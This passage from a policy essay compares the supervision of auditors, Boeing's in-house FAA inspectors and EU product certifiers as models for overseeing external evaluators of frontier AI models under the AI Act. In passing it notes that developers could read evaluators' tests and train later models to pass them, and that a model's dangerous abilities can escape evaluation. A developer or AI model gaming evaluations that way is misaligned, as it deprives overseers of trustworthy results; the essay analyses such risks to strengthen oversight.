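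In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new PCAOB chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, and three new members. Only one member of the old Board stayed. In June the Board proposed to drop a rule that the largest auditors must have an outside expert evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn (2026) in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*. The Board is redesigning its inspections to look more at firms' quality-control systems. In November it divided its enforcement staff into five units, one of them called the Super Intelligence Unit, according to Ceresney, June and Flinn (2026) in *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*.

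The inspection results for 2025 came out under the new leadership. EY's deficiency rate fell from 28% to 5%, and the Big Four's combined rate fell from 20% to 8%. Kramer, who is sceptical of the results, puts the odds that chance alone produced the combined fall at 1 in 14,000. But inspectors do not choose most audits at random, so a different selection could also have lowered the rate.

Kramer suspects that the Board, or less likely the SEC, removed findings that the inspectors had proposed. The reports on the Big Four are dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas a year earlier all four had the same date, and he thinks challenges from the firms would explain the difference. He also notes that both Logothetis and the SEC's chief accountant used to work at EY, and asks whether they stayed out of decisions about the firm. He has no evidence that they took part, and he calls his explanation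 speculative.

The firms may simply have improved, as they had the year before. Outsiders cannot tell whether they did, because the law keeps the draft reports secret. The Board may not be free to give an explanation, even an innocent one. Kramer suggests that Congress and the directors who hire the auditors ask to see the drafts, which the firms are allowed to show the directors.

The Board's example shows that a permanent supervisor can keep its staff, money and legal powers but become less willing to use them. The SEC changed the Board's direction using only its existing control over members and budgets.

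### Credit-rating agencies and Scholl's objection

Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, thinks the example of finance is a reason not to license AI evaluators at all. *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* is Scholl's response to Andrew Freedman's proposal for independent verification organizations. Under that proposal, a developer would choose a licensed evaluator and pay it for a certificate, which would give the developer some protection from lawsuits. Scholl expects developers to choose whichever evaluator is quickest and cheapest, so an evaluator that asked for more than the minimum would lose business.

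His main example is the credit-rating agencies, which grade bonds and other debts by how likely the borrower is to pay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid an agency to rate them. If an analyst objected to giving a bundle the top grade, AAA, the bank could go to another agency. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the government, found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

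Official recognition of the credit rating agencies made things worse. Many regulations allowed banks and funds to hold certain investments only if a recognised agency had rated them highly, so issuers needed a good rating whether or not anyone believed it. Punishment came late, and the agencies survived it comfortably. Standard & Poor's paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle claims over its ratings, and Moody's paid $864 million in 2017.

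Scholl is right that Freedman's proposal has several of the same features, but auditors have them too. The company chooses and pays its auditor and may well prefer a lenient one, and the law requires an audit regardless of what investors think of it. Yet the evidence suggests that auditors became more careful once the Board began to read their files. Before the crisis, nobody was reading the rating agencies' files in this way. In 2006 Congress gave the SEC some authority over the agencies but expressly forbade it to regulate how they determined their ratings. Congress did not require yearly examinations until 2010.

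The history of the agencies is a good argument against licensing evaluators and then leaving them alone, but it is weaker evidence that evaluators would fail under a supervisor that inspected their work every year.

Scholl's point about penalties is harder to answer. He notes that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, faced a fine of just $745,000, and that governments avoid destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. There are even fewer AI evaluators. It might take years for anyone else to do METR's work as well as METR does, so METR would know that a supervisor had reason not to revoke its licence.

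People who buy shares lose money when a company's accounts are false, so they have reason to want a strict auditor. Some companies that buy AI services, however, might prefer a model whose evaluator had asked for few restrictions, because most of the harm would fall on other people if the model helped somebody make a weapon. Evaluators would then have little to gain from a reputation for strictness.

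Scholl also discusses random assignment, in which developers could not choose their evaluator. He objects that it would remove the competition that is supposed to make evaluators invent better tests. When researchers randomly assigned pollution auditors in India and also changed who paid them, the audits became more accurate.

Developers can shop around for evaluators even when they pay nothing, because they decide which evaluators get access and on what terms. Brundage and colleagues therefore ask for standard terms of engagement as well as new ways of paying evaluators.

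### What carries over to AI

Many of the Board's methods would work for supervising AI evaluators. A fee on all developers could fund a supervisor, so that no single developer could threaten its budget. Evaluators could be required to keep working papers, including the prompts they gave models, the results they left out and each draft they sent to the developer. The supervisor could choose which evaluations to examine and keep its choice secret until the evaluator had closed its file.

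Rules about changing jobs would matter even more than in financial auditing, because AI safety is a small field and people move between developers and evaluators, as METR's founder did. Brundage and colleagues propose a waiting period for people who move between industry and auditing, in either direction. Given the KPMG case, a waiting period for the supervisor's staff would be sensible too, though it would make recruitment harder because few people have the necessary skills.

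The Board's timetable would be too slow for AI. In 2024 it mostly inspected audits of 2023 accounts, and it published the results for the largest firms in March 2025, its fastest publication to that point. A firm then has a year to correct its quality control. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a supervisor on this schedule would often criticise the evaluation of a model that hardly anyone still used.

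A bigger difference is that accounting has settled standards. If a company claims to have $10 million in a bank account, its auditor can ask the bank. The standards specify when to ask, and an inspector can look for the bank's reply in the file. An AI evaluator might report that a model cannot help a novice make a pathogen after trying 50 prompts or 5,000, with or without training the model to stop refusing. No settled standard specifies how much testing the evaluator must do. An inspector could check that the evaluator did what it said it did, but would need scientific judgement to decide whether that was enough.

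Financial supervisors also sometimes learn that an audit was wrong when a company restates its accounts or goes bankrupt. The Board can then examine what the auditor missed. Researchers can use these failures to evaluate inspections, as DeFond and Lennox did with misstatements.

Few events in AI safety show whether an evaluation was right. The Hugging Face attack was one, since it showed what OpenAI's tests and monitoring had failed to prevent. But a dangerous ability can go unnoticed in a model until the developer retires it, and then nobody learns that the evaluator missed it. False alarms are also hard to identify. If an evaluator warns that a model could help build a weapon and the developer blocks those requests, the absence of an attack does not show whether the warning was correct.

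AI evaluation also gives a supervisor far fewer cases to learn from. The Board inspected 171 firms in 2024, and their audits were similar enough to compare. Frontier developers release a handful of important models a year, and an evaluator may spend months inside one company on questions that nobody has asked before. A supervisor could read every evaluation instead of a sample and still have too few to calculate a meaningful deficiency rate.

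## Boeing's in-house inspectors and the Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, supervises inspectors who work for the manufacturer itself, whereas the accounting Board inspects firms that are separate from the companies they audit. About 1,500 Boeing employees confirm, on the FAA's behalf, that the company's aircraft meet federal safety rules. They know Boeing's designs and staff from the inside, and embedded AI evaluators are attractive for the same reason.

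In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after flight-control software pushed their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the aircraft without understanding what the software could do.

The fullest account of the certification is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But it draws heavily on Boeing's emails, and two other investigations support its main findings on delegation, one by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel the FAA commissioned to examine the certification, and the other by the Inspector General of the Transportation Department, the FAA's parent department.

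### How the FAA delegates its work

A manufacturer needs an FAA certificate for each new aircraft design. To get one, it must show that the design complies with the rules, and someone must examine the evidence and find that it does. The FAA has let private individuals make some of these findings for more than 50 years, because it has limited staff and manufacturers know their products best.

Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, many of them employees of manufacturers, and each had a regular contact at the agency. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization, which it phased in over four years. The FAA now authorises a company, which runs a unit of its own employees to do the work. During the 737 MAX project, the members of Boeing's unit were called authorized representatives.

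The FAA decides which tasks to delegate. In principle, it delegates well-understood, low-risk parts of a design and keeps anything new or critical to safety. For a delegated task, one of the company's representatives examines the tests and analyses and decides whether they show compliance. The FAA then reviews a risk-based selection of the unit's work and issues the certificate. It remains legally responsible for the result.

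Boeing paid and supervised its representatives, and selected them with little involvement from the FAA. The FAA could reject a representative's work or remove the person, but removals were very rare, and one under the older system took more than three years. Boeing's managers could exert influence more easily, because they controlled salaries and could settle a representative's concern before it reached the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

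Boeing also limited its representatives' contact with the FAA. According to the joint review, they could take only technical questions about how to show compliance to the FAA office that supervised Boeing. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that representatives once knew they would lose their livelihoods unless they made the same decisions the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

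Delegation had a good record before the crashes, with one passenger death on American airlines between 2010 and 2018. But most aircraft flying in those years had designs that predated the new system, so the record is better evidence for the older arrangement.

### The flight-control software

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one.

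Boeing knew by 2012 that an MCAS malfunction could be dangerous. That year, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and he found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The House Transportation Committee identified four authorized representatives who knew of this test. No rule required them to tell the FAA about it, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had.

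In June 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe the MCAS software. According to the minutes, if they emphasised it as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep the name MCAS inside the company and to present the software to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. An authorized representative agreed. Boeing later told the committee in a letter that the participants had simply agreed to keep using the name, but it left out the part of the record about how to present the software to outsiders.

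Another representative asked in December 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. Colleagues largely dismissed the question, and the FAA did not hear of it.

In March 2016, the Boeing managers in charge of the project approved a redesign that made the MCAS software more powerful by letting it move the tail further at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA group responsible for pilot training to let it remove MCAS from the flight manual. The group, which did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. But in a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group about MCAS. One of them stood trial, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

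In June 2016, after a test pilot had struggled with repeated MCAS activation, a representative asked whether pilots could cope with it. Boeing concluded that the software violated no requirement and made minor adjustments, and again nobody told the FAA.

The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots fought to keep the nose up. Less than five months later, MCAS activated four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed after six minutes.

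### What the FAA did not examine

The FAA originally delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91. The joint review found that the FAA had at first kept the safety documents on MCAS but later delegated them to Boeing as well.

Boeing did not update the relevant certification plans after the redesign or notify the FAA office that supervised the company. That office therefore learned only after the first crash that MCAS had become more powerful. FAA test pilots in Seattle knew about the change because it affected flights they took part in, but they did not inform the other offices.

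The Inspector General found in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, yet the FAA significantly misunderstood Boeing's MCAS software. The FAA also did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the Lion Air crash. A supervisor that checked only for compliance with the process would have found little wrong.

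The FAA's supervision had been moving in that direction for some time. In 2015 the Inspector General found that the problems the agency identified at companies with delegated powers were often minor, such as paperwork errors. Early in 2017, unions representing FAA staff objected to a plan to move engineers from reviewing designs before approval to auditing them afterwards, arguing that such audits were unlikely to catch an unsafe feature.

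The committee believes that the FAA's engineers would probably have recognised the danger if they had known all the details. That is plausible, but the test pilots knew about the redesign and do not seem to have raised an alarm, which makes it less certain.

### The 2020 law and the missing bolts

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires the FAA to approve each person a manufacturer selects for its in-house inspection unit and makes it illegal for supervisors to interfere with the unit's work. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can control the aircraft without a pilot's command, as MCAS did. The FAA may not delegate decisions about critical new features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

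In February 2021 Peter DeFazio, chair of the House Transportation Committee, urged the FAA to implement the law "without delay" (House Transportation Committee, 2021). Gates (2021) reported the same week, in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, that the Inspector General still saw much work ahead for the agency.

The next serious failure came from the factory. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that four bolts were missing. Boeing's workers had removed the panel for a repair without recording it, and nobody replaced the bolts when the panel went back on. The Safety Board blamed Boeing for inadequately training and supervising its workers. It also criticised the FAA,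 whose audits had not made Boeing correct repeated problems with its records of removed parts.

The FAA, not Boeing's in-house inspectors, had certified this aircraft as safe to fly, because in 2019 the agency had withdrawn Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX. By the time of certification, the cabin wall hid the missing bolts, and nothing in the records gave the agency a reason to look behind it. Taking over final approval was a sensible precaution after the crashes, but it did not help the agency find this defect.

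In February 2024 a panel of experts set up under the 2020 law published its review of Boeing's safety culture. The panel had begun work long before the Alaska Airlines accident and did not investigate it. It found that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that reduced opportunities to interfere with the representatives, but that managers could still retaliate against them, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide who is laid off first. The law had given the FAA a say in who joined the unit, but Boeing still paid the representatives.

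### Boeing's powers in 2025 and 2026

The FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years in May 2025. In September it let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX and for the 787, a larger airliner for which it had withdrawn the same power in 2022. Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks issuing the certificates. After eight months, the FAA (2026) reported "comparable production quality findings" from both, and from 20 July 2026 it let Boeing issue all the certificates for the two models.

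An earlier attempt to return these powers seems to have had a much weaker basis. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, from the travel blog View from the Wing, reports that FAA officials tried to return them in August 2023, and that the Inspector General found the officials had no objective criteria and had relied on only three inspections for the 787.

Comparing alternate weeks was a clear improvement. If Boeing's inspectors had been careless, they would probably have reported fewer problems in their weeks than the FAA did in its own. But they knew that the FAA was comparing their results with its own, and may have been more careful than usual. The two sides also examined different aircraft. To learn which problems Boeing's inspectors miss, the FAA would have to re-inspect some of the aircraft they have passed, without telling them in advance which ones.

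Also, an airworthiness certificate confirms only that a finished aircraft matches the approved design and is in a condition to fly safely. The comparison therefore shows little about how well Boeing's representatives judge new designs, which was the problem with MCAS.

### Too little expertise, or expertise overruled

The FAA may have failed because its staff could not question Boeing's representatives, or because its managers overrode staff who could.

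There is good evidence that the FAA was short of expertise. The joint review counted 24 engineers in the office that supervised Boeing, only six of them senior, compared with about 1,500 representatives. The office had two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, some of them new engineers with little certification experience. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported that the FAA was still struggling with limited engineering resources two years after the second crash.

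Delegation itself can cause such a shortage. The joint review suggested that the engineers reviewing the 737 MAX may have lacked technical insight because they had not been involved enough. Engineers who stop examining safety analyses get less practice at finding their weaknesses, and know less about the aircraft when something important changes. The agency then has more reason to delegate the next task.

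FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing in at least two cases. In one, specialists thought debris from a failing engine might cut the 737 MAX's rudder cables. The other concerned lightning protection on the 787. In both cases the specialists had understood the design well enough to object. In a survey that the FAA commissioned in 2019 and 2020, 56% of respondents in its certification service believed that external pressure got in the way of safety decisions. One employee said of the industry, "They just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want." But only a quarter of the staff who received the survey answered it, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond.

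For MCAS, a lack of expertise is the better explanation, though an incomplete one. The committee did not report that any FAA specialist had objected to the software and been overruled. The specialists mostly didn't know enough to object, partly because Boeing had kept important facts from them. More experienced engineers might have asked better questions, but they could not have assessed a redesign they had never heard of. FAA management may still have contributed indirectly, by delegating so much and by teaching staff that raising concerns was pointless.

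The two explanations call for different remedies in AI. If expertise is the weakness, government needs people who regularly repeat some of the evaluators' tests, because staff who only read reports would gradually lose the ability to judge them. These staff would also need to know when a model changes, because a developer might train it further after an evaluator has tested it, much as Boeing strengthened MCAS after others had formed their view of it.

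Hiring more experts would do little good if their managers ignored them. The supervising agency could require any manager who overrules a specialist to explain why in writing, and send the explanation to an inspector general or a committee of Congress. Someone outside the agency would then learn of the disagreement before an accident.

### Employees and outsiders

Unlike Boeing's representatives, AI evaluators who work inside a developer are not its employees, which is an important advantage. Anthropic cannot cut a METR researcher's salary or lay her off. It can decline to invite METR back, but METR has other work and other sources of money. Accenture's position is somewhat closer to that of Boeing's unit because Anthropic pays it directly, although Accenture's staff still answer to their own firm.

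The evaluators have less legal backing than Boeing's representatives, who act for the FAA by law. The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft if it is dissatisfied with the representatives' work. METR and the other embedded evaluators do not act for any public authority, and their contracts determine what they may see and whom they may tell.

Several of Boeing's representatives noticed the relevant problems. More than two years before the first crash, one asked about the single sensor and another asked about repeated activation. Colleagues at Boeing explained their concerns away, and the representatives had no specific duty to report them to the FAA. An AI evaluator could similarly find a serious flaw in a model and report it only to the developer. A law could prevent this by requiring evaluators to report such concerns directly to the supervisor, whether or not the developer considers them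 resolved.

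## Europe's private product certifiers, from breast implants to the AI Act

Boeing's in-house inspectors work for the company they check. For many products sold in the European Union, including medical devices and lifts, an outside firm does the checking, but the manufacturer chooses and pays it. EU law calls this firm a notified body, because a national government has notified the European Commission, the EU's executive, that it considers the firm competent. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, relies on notified bodies for some AI systems but has a different arrangement for the models that frontier developers train.

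A company that makes breast implants cannot sell them in the EU without a certificate from a certifier called a notified body. It may apply to any notified body that handles implants, in any member state. The certifier reads the design file, audits the factory's quality system (its procedures for buying materials, making the product and keeping records) and repeats the audits while the certificate is valid. An authority in the certifier's home country licenses the certifier (formally, "designates" it), monitors its work and can withdraw the designation. A certificate issued in one member state is valid in all of them, so a lenient authority can cause harm in other countries too.

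### Industrial silicone in breast implants

From 1997, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the implants of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France. The design file specified a medical-grade silicone gel from an American supplier. PIP bought some of that gel but filled most of its implants with a much cheaper gel that its staff mixed from industrial silicone. Around 300,000 women, possibly more, received PIP implants.

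TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that the company had about ten days' notice, which its staff used to hide documents and remove the containers of industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland mainly reviewed documents, which described a product that PIP mostly did not make. It never tested an implant or examined PIP's business records in that period.

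Audits of a quality system are good at catching carelessness, such as a missing record or an untrained worker, but poor at catching a manufacturer that keeps a separate set of papers for the auditor. The audit firm BF Borgers deceived its inspectors in a similar way. PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have been harder to fake, because other companies had copies. An auditor could have used them to discover that PIP was buying far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

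The French health regulator discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. Its inspectors found containers of the industrial silicone at the factory and stopped sales. A French court convicted Mas of aggravated fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

### What the courts held

PIP was insolvent, so patients sued the certifier. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. According to Brick Court Chambers, a set of London barristers, she argued that the certifier would have discovered the fraud if it had inspected the delivery notes and invoices.

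The German courts asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what the law had required of the certifier. In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, decided in February 2017, the court held that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. But if a certifier had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. Bristows' *Case analysis Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* explains that certifiers had some discretion over how to do their work but had to use due diligence.

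Under this rule, the certifier had no general duty to examine the records or the implants, which contained the evidence against PIP. A certifier that examines very little will rarely find anything that obliges it to look further. A law that made AI evaluators investigate only after a warning sign would have the same weakness.

The Court of Justice left national law to decide whether patients could claim damages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later in 2017, but in a different case in 2020 it accepted that a certifier could in principle be liable to patients. In France, a court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2015. France's highest court reopened the case in 2018, and in 2021 an appeals court in Paris found that the certifier had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland has maintained throughout that PIP deceived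 it.

Lawsuits eventually put pressure on the certifier, but the Paris ruling came 11 years after sales stopped. Lawsuits would probably work even less well against AI evaluators, because victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, let alone who evaluated it.

### Unannounced audits and joint assessments

In September 2013, without waiting for the courts, the Commission published a Recommendation on how certifiers should conduct audits. According to its recitals, as reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, certifiers had been interpreting the law differently, and the Recommendation addresses their most frequent shortcomings. It asked certifiers to visit each manufacturer without warning at least once every three years and to test a recently made device. It also asked them to compare how much approved raw material a manufacturer had bought with the quantity of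 finished products, a check that would probably have exposed PIP.

The Recommendation was not binding, and Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported that the *Schmitt* judgment raised doubts about whether certifiers still had to make unannounced visits. The EU settled the matter with the Medical Device Regulation, which it adopted two months after the judgment and began to apply in 2021. The Regulation requires certifiers to audit each manufacturer without notice at least once every five years and to test a sample of devices.

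The EU also changed how governments check the certifiers. Each country used to check its own certifiers, and had some reason to be lenient with a local business. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with the faults of a model that had been recalled, and found a Slovak certifier willing to approve it.

Since 2013 the national authority has had to assess certifiers together with officials from outside the country. Under the 2017 Regulation the team normally consists of one expert from the Commission and two from other member states. They read the certifier's application, visit its offices and record any disagreement with the national authority, which still makes the decision. Once a certifier is approved, the authority must check it every year, review a sample of its files and watch its auditors at work in a factory. The joint team originally had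 to return for a full reassessment after three years, but the Commission later extended the interval to five because certifiers were short of time. Medtech Insight's *European Commission Proposal To Free Up Notified Body Time* reported the change when it was still a proposal.

Joint assessment helps protect against a captured or complacent supervisor. American audit firms and Boeing each face a single national supervisor, with no peer agency present to object if it becomes lax. A government that supervised AI evaluators could invite officials from a foreign counterpart, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, to join some of its inspections, though security rules would limit what they could see.

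### Fewer certifiers and a long queue

The stricter rules sharply reduced the number of certifiers. MedDeviceGuide, a trade guide, puts the number under the old law at roughly 80. By May 2017, when the new Regulation entered into force, it was 55, according to Medtech Insight's *Hungary’s New Designation Pushes EU Medical Device Notified Body Count To 50*. Every certifier then had to qualify again. *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), by the certifiers' association Team-NB, counts 18 in 2020 and 42 in 2023. The total is now about 50.

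Some of the firms that left were presumably bad at the job. Others may have been competent but decided the new requirements cost too much. American audit firms also left the market after 2002, but in that case researchers could show the departing firms had been worse than those that stayed.

Manufacturers needed new certificates for devices they already sold. Certifiers could not keep up, so the EU extended the deadlines several times, according to A&O Shearman's *Medical devices*. GMP Compliance's *Survey Results from Team Notified Body on the MDR and IVDR* reports that the most common waiting time for a certificate is still 13 to 18 months.

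The shortage seems to be easing. *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the number of certificates roughly doubled in 2023 and again in 2024, but that growth slowed in 2025 and certifiers reduced their staff because they had less work. The long waits may now be due more to how certifiers and manufacturers work together. *Conformo.ai Launches AI Platform to Help Notified Bodies* (2026), a press release from a company that sells software to certifiers, attributes the waits to repeated rounds of questions to manufacturers. It adds that binding time limits for assessments will apply from 25 February 2027.

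Certification work is also very concentrated. By the end of 2025, two of Team-NB's 41 members had each issued more than 1,000 certificates under the new rules, while 33 had issued fewer than 300. Withdrawing the designation of either of the two largest would leave hundreds of manufacturers looking for a replacement, which gives authorities a strong reason to choose a milder measure.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed to relax several of the checks. Certifiers would conduct fewer routine audits, do more of them remotely, and make unannounced audits only "for-cause", according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025). Most certificates would no longer expire after five years, according to a UK government memorandum, although periodic reviews would continue. The proposal would also let the Commission charge fees for assessing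 and monitoring certifiers, according to the European Parliament's summary.

Limiting unannounced audits would undo part of the response to PIP. If TÜV Rheinland was as thoroughly deceived as it says, it would have had no cause to carry one out. Certifiers could still compare purchases with sales during an announced audit, and test implants bought on the open market, so the change would not bring back the system of 2008. But unannounced audits are most useful for checking manufacturers that nobody suspects, and the case for saving certifiers' time is weaker now that they are cutting staff.

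### Notified bodies under the AI Act

The AI Act sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that helps diagnose disease or sorts job applications. It regulates these systems separately from the general-purpose models that a company might build them on.

Companies assess many high-risk systems themselves, including those used in hiring, education and credit. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, sets out when they need a certifier, known as a notified body. The main case is biometric systems, which identify or categorise people or infer their emotions from their bodies. A company may assess these itself only if it has fully applied official technical standards; otherwise a notified body must assess them. If police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority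 acts as the certifier. AI in medical devices follows the procedures for devices, so the same certifier will often examine both.

A certifier can demand training data and run its own tests, but it can obtain the trained model only when other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. Each member state must have a notifying authority that designates and monitors certifiers. The authority can demand a certifier's files, including documents from the company under assessment, and can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. It must then identify any certificates the certifier should not have issued and have them withdrawn. If the authority does not act against an unfit certifier, the Commission can itself suspend or remove the certifier.

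These powers are considerable, but the Act omits the two main reforms that followed PIP. It has no joint assessments of certifiers, and its own audit procedure does not require unannounced visits. When a country designates a certifier, the Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object if the certifier holds an accreditation certificate, and two months if it does not. They see documents but do not visit the certifier. Joint assessments under the device rules will still cover medical device certifiers, but not firms that certify only biometric AI.

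A 2026 amendment, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), transferred responsibility for certain systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model to the Commission's AI Office. If such a system needs outside certification, the company applies to the Commission, which must assign the work to a notified body and can withdraw it immediately if the work is inadequate. The company still pays the notified body directly, but the notified body acts for the Commission and depends on it for further work of this kind, which should make it less eager to please the company.

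Few of these arrangements have begun to operate. The requirements for biometric and other stand-alone systems apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Existing certifiers of such products have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the Act. In May 2026 Team-NB expected that designations might not start until early 2027. The European Commission has acknowledged a lack of technical standards and delays in designating authorities and certifiers. BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* reports that the German company DEKRA was the first to gain accreditation for biometric AI. DEKRA would still need designation before it could certify anything under the Act.

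### How the AI Office can evaluate frontier models

The AI Office supervises developers of frontier models directly, so the models do not go to notified bodies. Developers must evaluate and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The office's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, as Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reported. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

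*Article 92* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying, if the documents the Office has obtained are insufficient. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel. The Commission may use its own staff or appoint independent experts.

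*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out the detailed rules. It allows the European Commission to demand source code, a model's weights (the numbers produced by training) and any access that the developer's own employees have. A developer that refuses risks a fine, whereas METR's access at Anthropic depends on the company's consent.

The Commission can also make a developer switch off logging that would record the Commission's tests, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Otherwise the developer could read the questions, work out what the evaluator suspects, and train later models to do well on the same test. In its comments on the draft rules, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risks, argued that spelling out the forms of access was essential to detecting systemic risks.

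When appointing experts, the Commission must assess their independence by considering whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether they have had a contract with any developer during at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research have agreements with OpenAI, so they would have to explain these ties. The ties need not disqualify them, and a rigid ban would exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models.

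The Commission may dismiss an expert who loses independence or fails to protect confidential information. It may also dismiss an expert if a developer clearly proves that the expert does not meet the legal criteria, which include competence and diligence. Developers can therefore challenge a careless or unfair expert, but they have little reason to challenge one whose carelessness favours them, so the Commission's staff would have to notice such cases themselves.

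The AI Act generally does not apply to research and development before a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so the AI Office might have had no right to evaluate it, even if its powers had been in effect at the time.

### Who supervises the external evaluators

Developers can meet their obligations under the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, developers should have their most capable models tested by qualified, independent external evaluators as well as their own staff.

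It allows two exceptions. A developer does not need external evaluators if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The chapter suggests a public call lasting 20 business days as one way to search. The second exception is understandable while the field is small, but it gives developers less reason to help the field grow. The developer chooses the evaluators, explains its choice to the AI Office and includes any available reports from them in the safety report it submits.

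As of late 2026, nobody in the EU supervises these evaluators directly. They need no designation from a notifying authority, and the AI Office has no specific power to inspect their work or suspend them. It can tell a developer that an evaluation was inadequate, and the developer would then probably look for a different evaluator. But the AI Office would first have to discover that the evaluation was inadequate, and the report may not show which tests the evaluator abandoned or which findings it softened.

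The AI Office's powers are the reverse of the American accounting Board's. It can compel the developer but has no comparable right to the evaluator's papers. If METR's investigation had concerned a model covered by the Act, the AI Office could have asked OpenAI for the successive drafts METR sent it and the comments it returned, but could not have required METR to hand over notes that OpenAI had never seen.

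The AI Office could also repeat some of an evaluator's tests on the same model, with deeper access than the evaluator had. Such a re-inspection would reveal errors that reading alone would not. But Article 92 provides for evaluations of a developer's compliance or of a systemic risk, so routine checks on the quality of evaluators' work would fit only if the AI Office could connect each check to one of these purposes. It would also need enough technical staff to do them.

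The AI Act's articles on notified bodies already contain most of what direct supervision would require: access to files, suspension, and the Commission's power to step in when a national authority does nothing. The EU could extend these provisions to evaluators of general-purpose models, preferably with the joint assessments that the Act left out, but it would need to amend the Act. The history of medical devices suggests admitting evaluators gradually, so that a shortage of them does not become a reason to weaken the checks.

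## Second inspections in Gujarat's factories and American hospitals

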